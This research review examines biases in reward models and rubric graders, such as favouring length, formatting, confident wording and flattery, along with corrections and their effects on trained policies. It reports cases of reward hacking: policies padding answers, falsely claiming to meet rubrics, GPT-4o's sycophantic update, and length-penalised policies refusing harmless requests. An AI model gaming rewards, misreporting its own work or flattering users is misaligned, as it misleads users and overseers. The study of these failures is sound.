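He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices. They give the language model a prompt and two answers, tell it which answer scored higher, and have it propose behaviours that might account for the difference. They test each proposal by having a rewriter add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They then train the language model with a round of DPO, using the proposals that pass both tests as the preferred examples.

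With FsfairX as the reward model, this training raised the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%. The share was 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for the method of Jiang and colleagues, with GPT-4o choosing three of the 15 fixed attributes for each pair. Open-ended descriptions therefore account for the scores better than the fixed list does, though more than half of them still fail at least one test.

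He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and grouped the results into six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- widening the scope of the answer
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

For the last of these, the researchers' example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction that had no such figure.

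To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers added them to rejected answers and trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. The model's score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, while training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 70.1%. The patterns evidently overlap with biases that the benchmark measures.

That overlap also raises a doubt about how open the search was. Padding and assertive wording were already well-known biases, and the explainer's training data included two collections chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking. One was the set of rewritten answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues, which exaggerate length, jargon and flattery. The explainer may have learned to look for these known biases. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, took the precaution of not telling the language model their purpose. The list from He and colleagues is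 open to the same objection as one that depends on Claude, because they also relied on a language model to decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality.

### When a search finds nothing

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface clues in a dataset's labels without using a reward model. In the benchmark RewardBench2, it found length and formatting clues, including simple counts of list items, without being told to look for them. In the part on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate clues was significant. The paper acknowledges that this part may contain no surface clues, or may contain some that the program cannot express. The same doubt applies to the 13 topics on which Wang and colleagues found no biases.

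## Do the findings hold for other datasets and reward models?

Many of the findings hold only in part. The size of a style bias, and sometimes its direction, depends on the training data, the test prompts and the reward model. Most of the evidence comes from English prompts and a few related open-weight models. The table compares ten of the main studies.

| Study | Prompts or answers | Reward models | How the attribute varied | Standard of error |
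|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4,000 answers from one policy | One, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data | Natural differences in length | None |
| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT, Stack and RLCD | Three, all starting from Llama 7B | Natural differences in length among eight answers to a prompt | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | 266 misconceptions | One, from the training of Claude 2 | Replies that agree with the user or correct them | Factual accuracy |
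| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena prompts, 200 pairs per format | Three, all starting from Llama 3 8B | Researchers removed the format | A 50% win rate |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts in chat, coding, maths and safety | Nearly 40 | GPT-4o removed Markdown and shortened answers | Correctness or safety |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 100 questions per attribute | Four, all trained on one Skywork dataset | GPT-4o exaggerated the attribute or toned it down | Majority of three people |
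| JudgeBiasBench | Up to 500 pairs per attribute | Seven | Gemini 2.0 Flash added or removed the attribute | Earlier human choices |
| *One Bias After Another* | Four collections of questions with known answers | Five, three of them from Skywork | Fixed phrases, or rewriting by a small Llama | The correct answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Model-written prompts on 20 topics, plus 512 mixed prompts | One, from Skywork | Three language models rewrote answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
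| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs | Five | Natural differences in length and Markdown | Users' votes |

### Related reward models

Only RM-Bench covers a large number of reward models. Several of the other studies test models that are closely related. The three that Zhang and colleagues tested all start from the same Llama model, and one of them, OffsetBias, is a further-trained version of another, FsfairX. The four in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were all trained on the same preference pairs. Three of the studies also share a model, Skywork-Llama-8B. It is the only model that Wang and colleagues searched for biases, one of the five in *One Bias After Another*, and the one that *Reward Bias Substitution* used to train its policies.

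*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social alignment, acknowledges that two of its five reward models were trained on data with a common origin and that only one doesn't derive from Llama or Mistral.

Related models tend to give similar results, so a test of five is less informative than it sounds. If the results for any two of n models have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as an average over

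n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.7. The true correlation for style biases is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a less closely related model can behave quite differently. They also tested Zephyr, a policy from the Mistral family that was trained directly on preference pairs, so its probabilities can be turned into scores. Zephyr scored the version with bold text higher only 37.5% of the time and the version with exclamation marks higher 72% of the time, the reverse of the pattern in all three reward models. The researchers point to Zephyr's training data, in which the preferred answers showed less format bias. But Zephyr also has a different underlying model and training method, and any of these three differences could be responsible.

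### Balancing the training data

Singhal and colleagues tested whether their reward models favoured length because the preferred answers in the training data tended to be longer. They grouped the preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens. Then they discarded pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often in each group, so that length alone couldn't predict which answer was preferred. For example, if the longer answer had won in 300 pairs with a gap of about 20 tokens and the shorter one in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300.

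| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in the data, in tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length, before balancing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation, after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, before balancing | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

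A researcher who used only Stack would conclude that balancing the data removes length bias, while one who used only RLCD would conclude that the imbalance hardly matters.

The result for WebGPT is less encouraging than its correlation suggests. The balanced reward model matched only 52.6% of held-out labels, while always choosing the longer answer matches 55.7%. The model seems to have learned very little, and a reward model that scores at random has no correlation with length either. On Stack, the correlation disappeared and the model still picked the better answer most of the time.

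Singhal and colleagues suggest that length bias may be harder to eliminate on RLCD. Some of the remaining correlation between length and reward may not be bias, though. RLCD replies are so short that one extra sentence may be the only useful one. A language model wrote the worse replies after being given instructions such as to be unhelpful, so the reward model may have learned to recognise helpful detail, which makes replies longer.

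The policies trained with the balanced reward models also differed between datasets. On Stack, answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 from the ordinary policy, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers shortened only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the annotators preferred them 44% of the time. The researchers report no policy for WebGPT.

Another change to the data affected the reward models more evenly. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even one people had rejected, counted as better than an answer to a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD without reducing accuracy on any of them. Yet simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy's answers to the ordinary policy's 58% of the time on Stack and only 44% on RLCD. The three datasets differ in subject, answer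 length and source of labels, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these matters.

### Broad and narrow prompts

The same reward model can show different biases on different prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, preferred lists on how-to requests but not on the broad mix of prompts that Wang and colleagues tried, where it favoured only bold text among the seven formats they tested. Subject matter may not explain the difference, though, because a language model wrote the how-to prompts, while the mixed ones came from existing datasets.

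The preference for triple spaces between words, the oddest one their search found, varies even more. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on all 20 of their topics, with 240 measurements for each. The table shows ten of the topics, with 95% margins of error.

| Topic | Points added by triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The AI's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
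| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Emotional support | +0.20 ± 0.45 |
| School maths | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Scientific explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The effect is clearly positive on 11 of the 20 topics, clearly negative on 7 and unclear on 2. The average over all 20 is 0.07 points, so a study that weighted the topics equally and reported only the average would have found almost no effect, even though the effect on single topics is large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.37 points means a 91% chance that a person would prefer the version with triple spaces, and a gap of −3.68 means a chance of about 2%.

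Wang and colleagues observe that the preference tends to appear when users want conversational text. That fits the penalties for code and maths, where layout matters more, but it doesn't explain why the same spacing gains a point in medical advice and loses more than two in explanations of science.

*Reward Bias Substitution* builds this dependence into its definition of how much a score relies on an attribute. The definition uses an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers on which researchers measure a bias, and takes the weights of the attributes in the best linear approximation to the score. For a single attribute, with attribute and score both measured from their averages, the weight is

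average of (attribute × score) / average of (attribute²).

Both averages change with the audit set, so the weight depends on the audit set as well as the reward model. A report that a reward model favours triple spaces by 1.4 points means little unless it also says which prompts were used.

Different parts of a benchmark can also reward different styles. *UNMASK* found that length and formatting were mostly signs of a rejected answer in the Focus subset of RewardBench2. The main clue was Markdown headings in the factuality subset and an apologetic refusal in the safety subset. A reward model that gives lower scores to long, formatted answers would therefore gain points on Focus without judging content any better.

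### Graders that read a rubric

Some developers now train policies without a conventional reward model. They write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model mark each criterion as met or not met. When all the weights are positive, the score is

weight of the criteria met / total weight.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that answers grew much longer during training, even though nothing in a rubric needs to mention length. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then evaluated the results.

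The clearest conflict came from the medical policy trained with the strong grader. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without them, it preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. The panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
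| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria about whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 8.6% went to criteria about whether a claim is true or something unwanted is absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers contained more claims, including more false ones.

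A rubric can reward adding material even when that material contains an error. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give nine points for things the answer should mention and one for avoiding false statements. Adding a paragraph that covers a missing three-point item would raise the score by 0.3, while an error in that paragraph would lower it by at most 0.1, or not at all if the grader missed it.

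The researchers call their evidence for this explanation correlational, because they did not retrain the policy on rubrics with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel's LLM judges preferred the starting model's shorter answers. LLM judges often favour long answers, so this result is more convincing than the opposite would have been. However, the judges had to rate conciseness, which may have drawn their attention to length.

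This differs from the length bias of older reward models, which can learn from preference pairs to value length itself. A rubric rewards content, so the policy writes longer answers to include more of it. Removing any bias the grader has toward long answers would not remove that incentive.

A weak grader adds errors of its own. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the policy's grader that the whole panel rejected. Over the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The graders often gave credit when an answer covered only half of a criterion or merely implied the required point.

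Tone can influence rubric graders too. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that gave high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was completely absent. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 training steps, a keyword filter flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers. The filter must also have flagged accurate claims, so this count overstates the number of misleading answers. This resembles the reward models' preference for confident answers, but here the confidence is about the answer's own quality.

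*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards rose and then fell on prompts unlike those in training. Gao and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with ordinary reward models.

### Graders that reason first

Other new graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the evidence on them comes mostly from LLM judges. On JudgeBiasBench, formatting swayed o4-mini, a reasoning model, less than it swayed any of the seven reward models. But o4-mini is also more capable than most of those reward models, so its reasoning may not explain the difference. Running one grader on the same pairs with and without its reasoning would separate the two explanations.

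Generative reward models, which produce text before or instead of a score, can still have style bias. Skywork-Critic, which writes its verdict as text, favoured every format that Zhang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues suggest generative reward models as a subject for future work.

### Other languages

None of the ten studies in the first table reports a style bias separately for any non-English language, and Liu and colleagues removed all non-English conversations. Researchers have tested reward models in other languages, but for different faults.

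*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested whether four reward models' scores shift with the language, using professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. A shift alone need not change which answer wins, because a reward model could score every Hindi answer two points higher and still rank the Hindi answers correctly.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models score inconsistently across languages. Skywork-Qwen-8B was most consistent on Chinese prompts, while two reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The paper hypothesises that the languages in each model's pretraining data explain the pattern.

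Direct evidence on length comes from LLM judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people in English, Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller judges favoured them by about two points less than people did. *PRIMEAPE* also found that the judges' preference for whichever answer came first varied by language, averaging 0.21 in English and 0.07 in Hindi on a scale where 0 means no preference.

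The choice of dataset also matters in multilingual tests. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text. Its measure of length bias for the open models was mostly above 50% on one benchmark and below 50% on the other.

No published study appears to have tested whether reward models favour length, lists or confident wording in languages other than English. The English results may not carry over. For example, speakers of some languages hedge to be polite, so a reward model that treats every hedge as a sign of doubt could penalise polite answers.

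### Long conversations and private reward models

Some of the older studies used conversations. RLCD contains dialogues with several turns, and Shen and colleagues' example about a proverb is the second question in an exchange. But these studies didn't compare early replies in a conversation with later ones. Liu and colleagues kept only single exchanges, and the mathematics of *Reward Bias Substitution* also treats each prompt and answer separately.

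These biases might well change over a long conversation, but this therefore remains untested. Once a user has objected twice, there are more objections for a flattering reply to echo, and a long list that suits an opening question can be tiresome as the tenth reply. The ten studies also do not cover long tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps.

Evidence about companies' own reward models is also scarce. The only one in the table that helped train a commercial chatbot is the Claude 2 reward model from 2023, which Sharma and colleagues had access to and tested for sycophancy. OpenAI's work on summaries and Google's work on averaging reward models also used private models, but these were research systems. No public study appears to have measured length, formatting and hedging biases in a reward model behind a current commercial chatbot. Outsiders can't run such tests because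 the companies don't release these models.

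## What happens when the reward is corrected and trained on?

Training a policy on a corrected reward model usually makes its answers shorter and sometimes better, but it can also do damage that the usual tests miss. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's answers by a sixth, and the policy's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

### Which biases reach the policy

Training can only make the policy do more of what it already does. When β, the weight on the drift penalty, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an attribute worth 0.3 points by about 20. If one answer in ten has the attribute at the start, 69% will have it afterwards. If only one in a million has it, as may be true of triple spaces, the share rises to about one in 50,000, and a real training run may never sample such an answer.

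The size of a bias on an audit set is a poor guide to its effect on the policy. Training can't reinforce something the policy never does, so even a strong preference for it is harmless, but a slight preference for something the policy does in one answer in ten can change its whole style.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

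This can happen even when the primary signal has no fault, so testing the primary reward model alone would not reveal the problem. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.1, the flattering answer is 0.7 points behind in total. With a weight of 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery.

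*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, and OpenAI went ahead with the update. Those tests relied on much the same evidence as the thumbs ratings, users' immediate reactions, so they were unlikely to show that the ratings rewarded the wrong thing. The remedies in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* include changes to both training and system prompts. The episode shows that a reward signal can alter a deployed model within one update, but not how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

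The other case began with a seemingly harmless preference in the reward signal used to train Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be playful. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures such as goblins, and that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

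Those shares alone don't show that the reward caused the habit, because instructions to be playful could have the same effect. OpenAI got better evidence by comparing training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't, which holds the prompt fixed. It also reports that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to training with it. The company thinks later training may have used some rewarded answers as examples. It shut off the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. An audit on ordinary prompts would probably have missed this preference, and few people would have thought to test for goblins.

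### Separate heads for length and quality

ODIN, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2024, builds the correction into the reward model's training. The model has two final layers, a length head and a quality head, instead of one, and is trained so that the sum of their outputs predicts which answer people preferred. Training also pushes the length head's output to correlate with length and the quality head's output not to. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality head.

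According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the quality head's correlation with length fell to near zero with little loss of accuracy on preference pairs, and policies trained with ODIN outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. Most of the policy comparisons were indirect, since the judges compared each policy with the starting model.

Two later attempts to reproduce the advantage failed, but neither is conclusive. In a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues, ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. The two policies had equal amounts of training, but ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's 261, so the test did not compare them at equal length. Kim and colleagues' ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, which suggests that their training run went wrong.

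Bu and colleagues were mainly concerned with overcorrection, because some prompts call for a long answer. Separate heads and length-balanced training data each more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer. Balancing the data also produced a policy whose answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. This policy won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%.

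Their alternative keeps the length head and learns from the prompt how much it should count:

score = quality head + (weight for this prompt) × length head.

A question about the capital of Peru could get a weight on length near zero, and a request for a detailed travel plan could get a larger weight. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy. The result comes from a single training run judged by GPT-4o, but it supports the view that a reward model should sometimes favour longer answers.

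### Subtracting a fitted curve

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. It treats each score as the answer's true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus at a given length, it fits a curve to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to the closest. The corrected gap between two answers is then

(score 1 − score 2) − (curve at length 1 − curve at length 2).

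If the curve is at 1.5 points for 2,000 characters and 0.9 for 800, the correction subtracts 0.6 points more from the longer answer, so a 0.4-point lead over the shorter one becomes a 0.2-point deficit. Like any correction that subtracts the whole length trend, this assumes that longer answers are no better on average.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 percentage points on average. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22, and the more biased models gained more. Deducting a fixed amount per character instead raised scores by 2.18 points on average. Correcting 300,000 reward scores with the fitted curve takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

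Shinoda and colleagues tested how the correction affects a policy. They used FsfairX, with and without the correction, to label preference pairs, and trained two language models on the results. They also tried their own method, which finds the neurons whose activity tracks five style attributes (fewer than 2% of all neurons) and fixes them at their median values. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' answers with its own.

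| Policy | Correction to FsfairX | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fitted curve | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed neurons | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 55.3% | 58.6% | 1,931 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fitted curve | 60.6% | 51.3% | 1,522 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed neurons | 57.8% | 60.5% | 1,923 |

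The fitted curve raised the length-adjusted win rate by about five points but lowered the plain win rate, so whether it helped depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is justified. Fixing neurons raised both win rates, but it seems to avoid the trade-off partly by correcting very little. The length of the answers barely changed, and FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

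### Editing the reward model's internals

*One Bias After Another* removes a bias from the reward model's activations. To find a direction for verbosity, the Stanford group averaged the final activations for verbose correct maths solutions, did the same for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. For an answer with activations h, the corrected activations are

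h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. The reward model then scores what is left.

This narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions in the group's maths test without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. Removing a direction for hedging also worked well. All five reward models then preferred the plain version of an answer when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they hadn't. Overall accuracy on RewardBench2 did not fall significantly. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for the styles of particular language models, which no single direction seems to capture.

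BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, edits the weights of the final layer instead. That layer computes

score = w · h + b,

so removing a direction from the weights w has exactly the same effect on the score as removing it from the activations h. What BiasReducer adds is a way to choose the directions and how much of each to remove. It learns a direction for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each one, it picks the strength of edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. Given a new dataset, it checks which attributes the scores depend on and combines the most relevant edits. It doesn't need to know which answers are better.

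Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's hard pairs (from 52.5% to 60.8%), 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict (from 32.8% to 50.8%) and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench (from 67.0% to 73.9%). Retraining the reward models with a rival method gained between 4 and 5 points on each. But in all three tests, the worse answer has the style that reward models tend to score higher. A reward model that had only learned to score long, formatted answers lower would improve on them too, as FsfairX did on hard pairs after the fitted-curve correction.

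The results for trained policies are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues used one of the five reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, to train two small policies, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words under the original reward but only to 285 under the corrected one. Their quality was also slightly higher under the corrected reward (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was the same under both rewards, but the sycophancy rating was 0.11 under the original and 0.03 under the corrected one.

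### When the pooled correlation misleads

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested two of these corrections, the fitted curve and the removed direction, on the five reward models from the maths test of verbosity. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, before and after correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, the fitted curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation, the one that matters for best-of-64, rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

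That rise is small, but with the signs included, the average within-prompt correlation went from +0.08 to −0.10, so a slight preference for longer answers became a slight preference for shorter ones. The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare the answers picked after correction with those picked before.

| | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
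|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation, no correction | +0.168 | −0.061 | +0.134 | +0.065 | +0.088 |
| Within-prompt correlation, fitted curve | +0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Within-prompt correlation, direction removed | +0.005 | −0.011 | +0.087 | +0.032 | +0.041 |
| Win rate, fitted curve | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| Win rate, direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

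The fitted curve is wrong because it treats differences between prompts as an effect of length. In the invented example about Peru and the refrigerator, the score falls by 1 point for every ten extra words among answers to the same prompt, but a straight line through all six answers rises by 0.27 points. Subtracting that line steepens the fall within each prompt to 1.27 points per ten words.

Removing a direction did better than the fitted curve on four of the five reward models, probably because the researchers had estimated the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt. It did worst on AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already gave longer answers slightly lower scores. On grade-school maths, neither correction changed the accuracy of the chosen answers much, except that removing the direction raised it by 3.6 points for DeBERTa and the fitted curve lowered it by 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

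The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the fitted curve. The researchers used its standard settings without tuning them for each reward model, and three of the researchers had also worked on the rival method. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, so the more important result is that the pooled correlation did not predict the losses.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The same researchers then trained a policy with a simple length correction. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used the reward

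Skywork-Llama-8B's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

on prompts from UltraFeedback. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, four in this case, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers tried three values of λ, with four runs of 600 steps for each. They then asked the policies 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and had them state the probability that each answer was right.

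| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. The correction would have looked successful to anyone who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy.

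The researchers call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the penalty lowered the reward for longer responses, so the policy learned another way to score highly. Reward models give higher scores to confident wording, and removing a hedge also shortens the response.

The figures support only part of this account. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A reward for confidence doesn't explain why the policy got more facts wrong. The length penalty may have been too strong. With λ at 8, cutting 38 tokens raises the reward by about 3 points. When two answers differ by that much, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward for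 confidence caused the change. They suggest checking how the reward model's scores vary with stated confidence among answers of equal length to the same prompt.

The drop in accuracy is fairly well established for this setup. The 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52% with the strongest penalty, compared with 53% to 58% without one, though the width of the first interval suggests that the four runs differed a good deal. The changes at λ = 4 could be chance. It is unknown whether the result would hold elsewhere, because the experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and capped answers at 256 tokens, so the policy never wrote the long answers that length corrections usually target.

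Miao and colleagues provide a little evidence from other setups. In 2025 they applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies, with a different reward model. They reported that answer quality still declined late in training and that the policies began to refuse harmless requests, though they gave examples of the refusals rather than counts.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so a policy penalised for length could come to favour such answers. In the training run, however, sycophancy showed no clear trend. Before training, the policy already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected,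 which left less room for an increase.

### Why an audit set cannot settle the matter

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on an audit set (a fixed collection of prompts and answers) alone can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another attribute. The result of training depends partly on the starting policy, and the audit set contains no information about that policy.

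The proof uses a simple case in which the attributes of the starting policy's answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of those attributes. Removing the reward for length then changes the average level of any other attribute by

−(weight on length) × (covariance of the attribute with length) / β.

The covariance measures how the attribute and length vary together in the starting policy's answers. If the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. The same formula applies to true quality.

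The invented example below applies the same correction to four starting policies. The weight on length equals β, so each change, measured in standard deviations, is the negative of the covariance.

| Starting policy | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Bias removed |
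| B | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| C | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Bias displaced |
| D | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit set, so every audit score is the same across rows. A larger audit set wouldn't change that, and neither would knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

Tests that check only which answer scores higher also cannot detect a change in the scale of the scores. A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty.

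The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but they can still be useful. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of error and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. An audit can also expose a side effect if it includes pairs that test for it. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted their training data to reduce style bias, accuracy fell by 44 points on RM-Bench's easy pairs for harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The reward model had apparently begun to favour short refusals.

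To find out what a correction does to a policy, researchers have to optimise against the reward with and without the correction and compare the resulting answers. They need an independent measure of quality, such as factual accuracy, and measurements of attributes the correction did not target. The paper proves that this evidence is sufficient, although that follows almost directly from how it defines the four outcomes. It recommends using at least two unrelated starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Researchers can begin with best-of-N, which takes little compute because it selects from the policy's own answers. Even a thorough comparison can rule out displacement only onto the attributes that were measured.

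If quality falls, repeating the comparison with a weaker correction can help show why. If half the correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no amount helps, the correction is probably removing something that made the answers better.

### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

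- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell. For two of them, the fitted curve and the removed direction, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not track a full set of other attributes.
- Thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the attribute that changed in the researchers' own training run.

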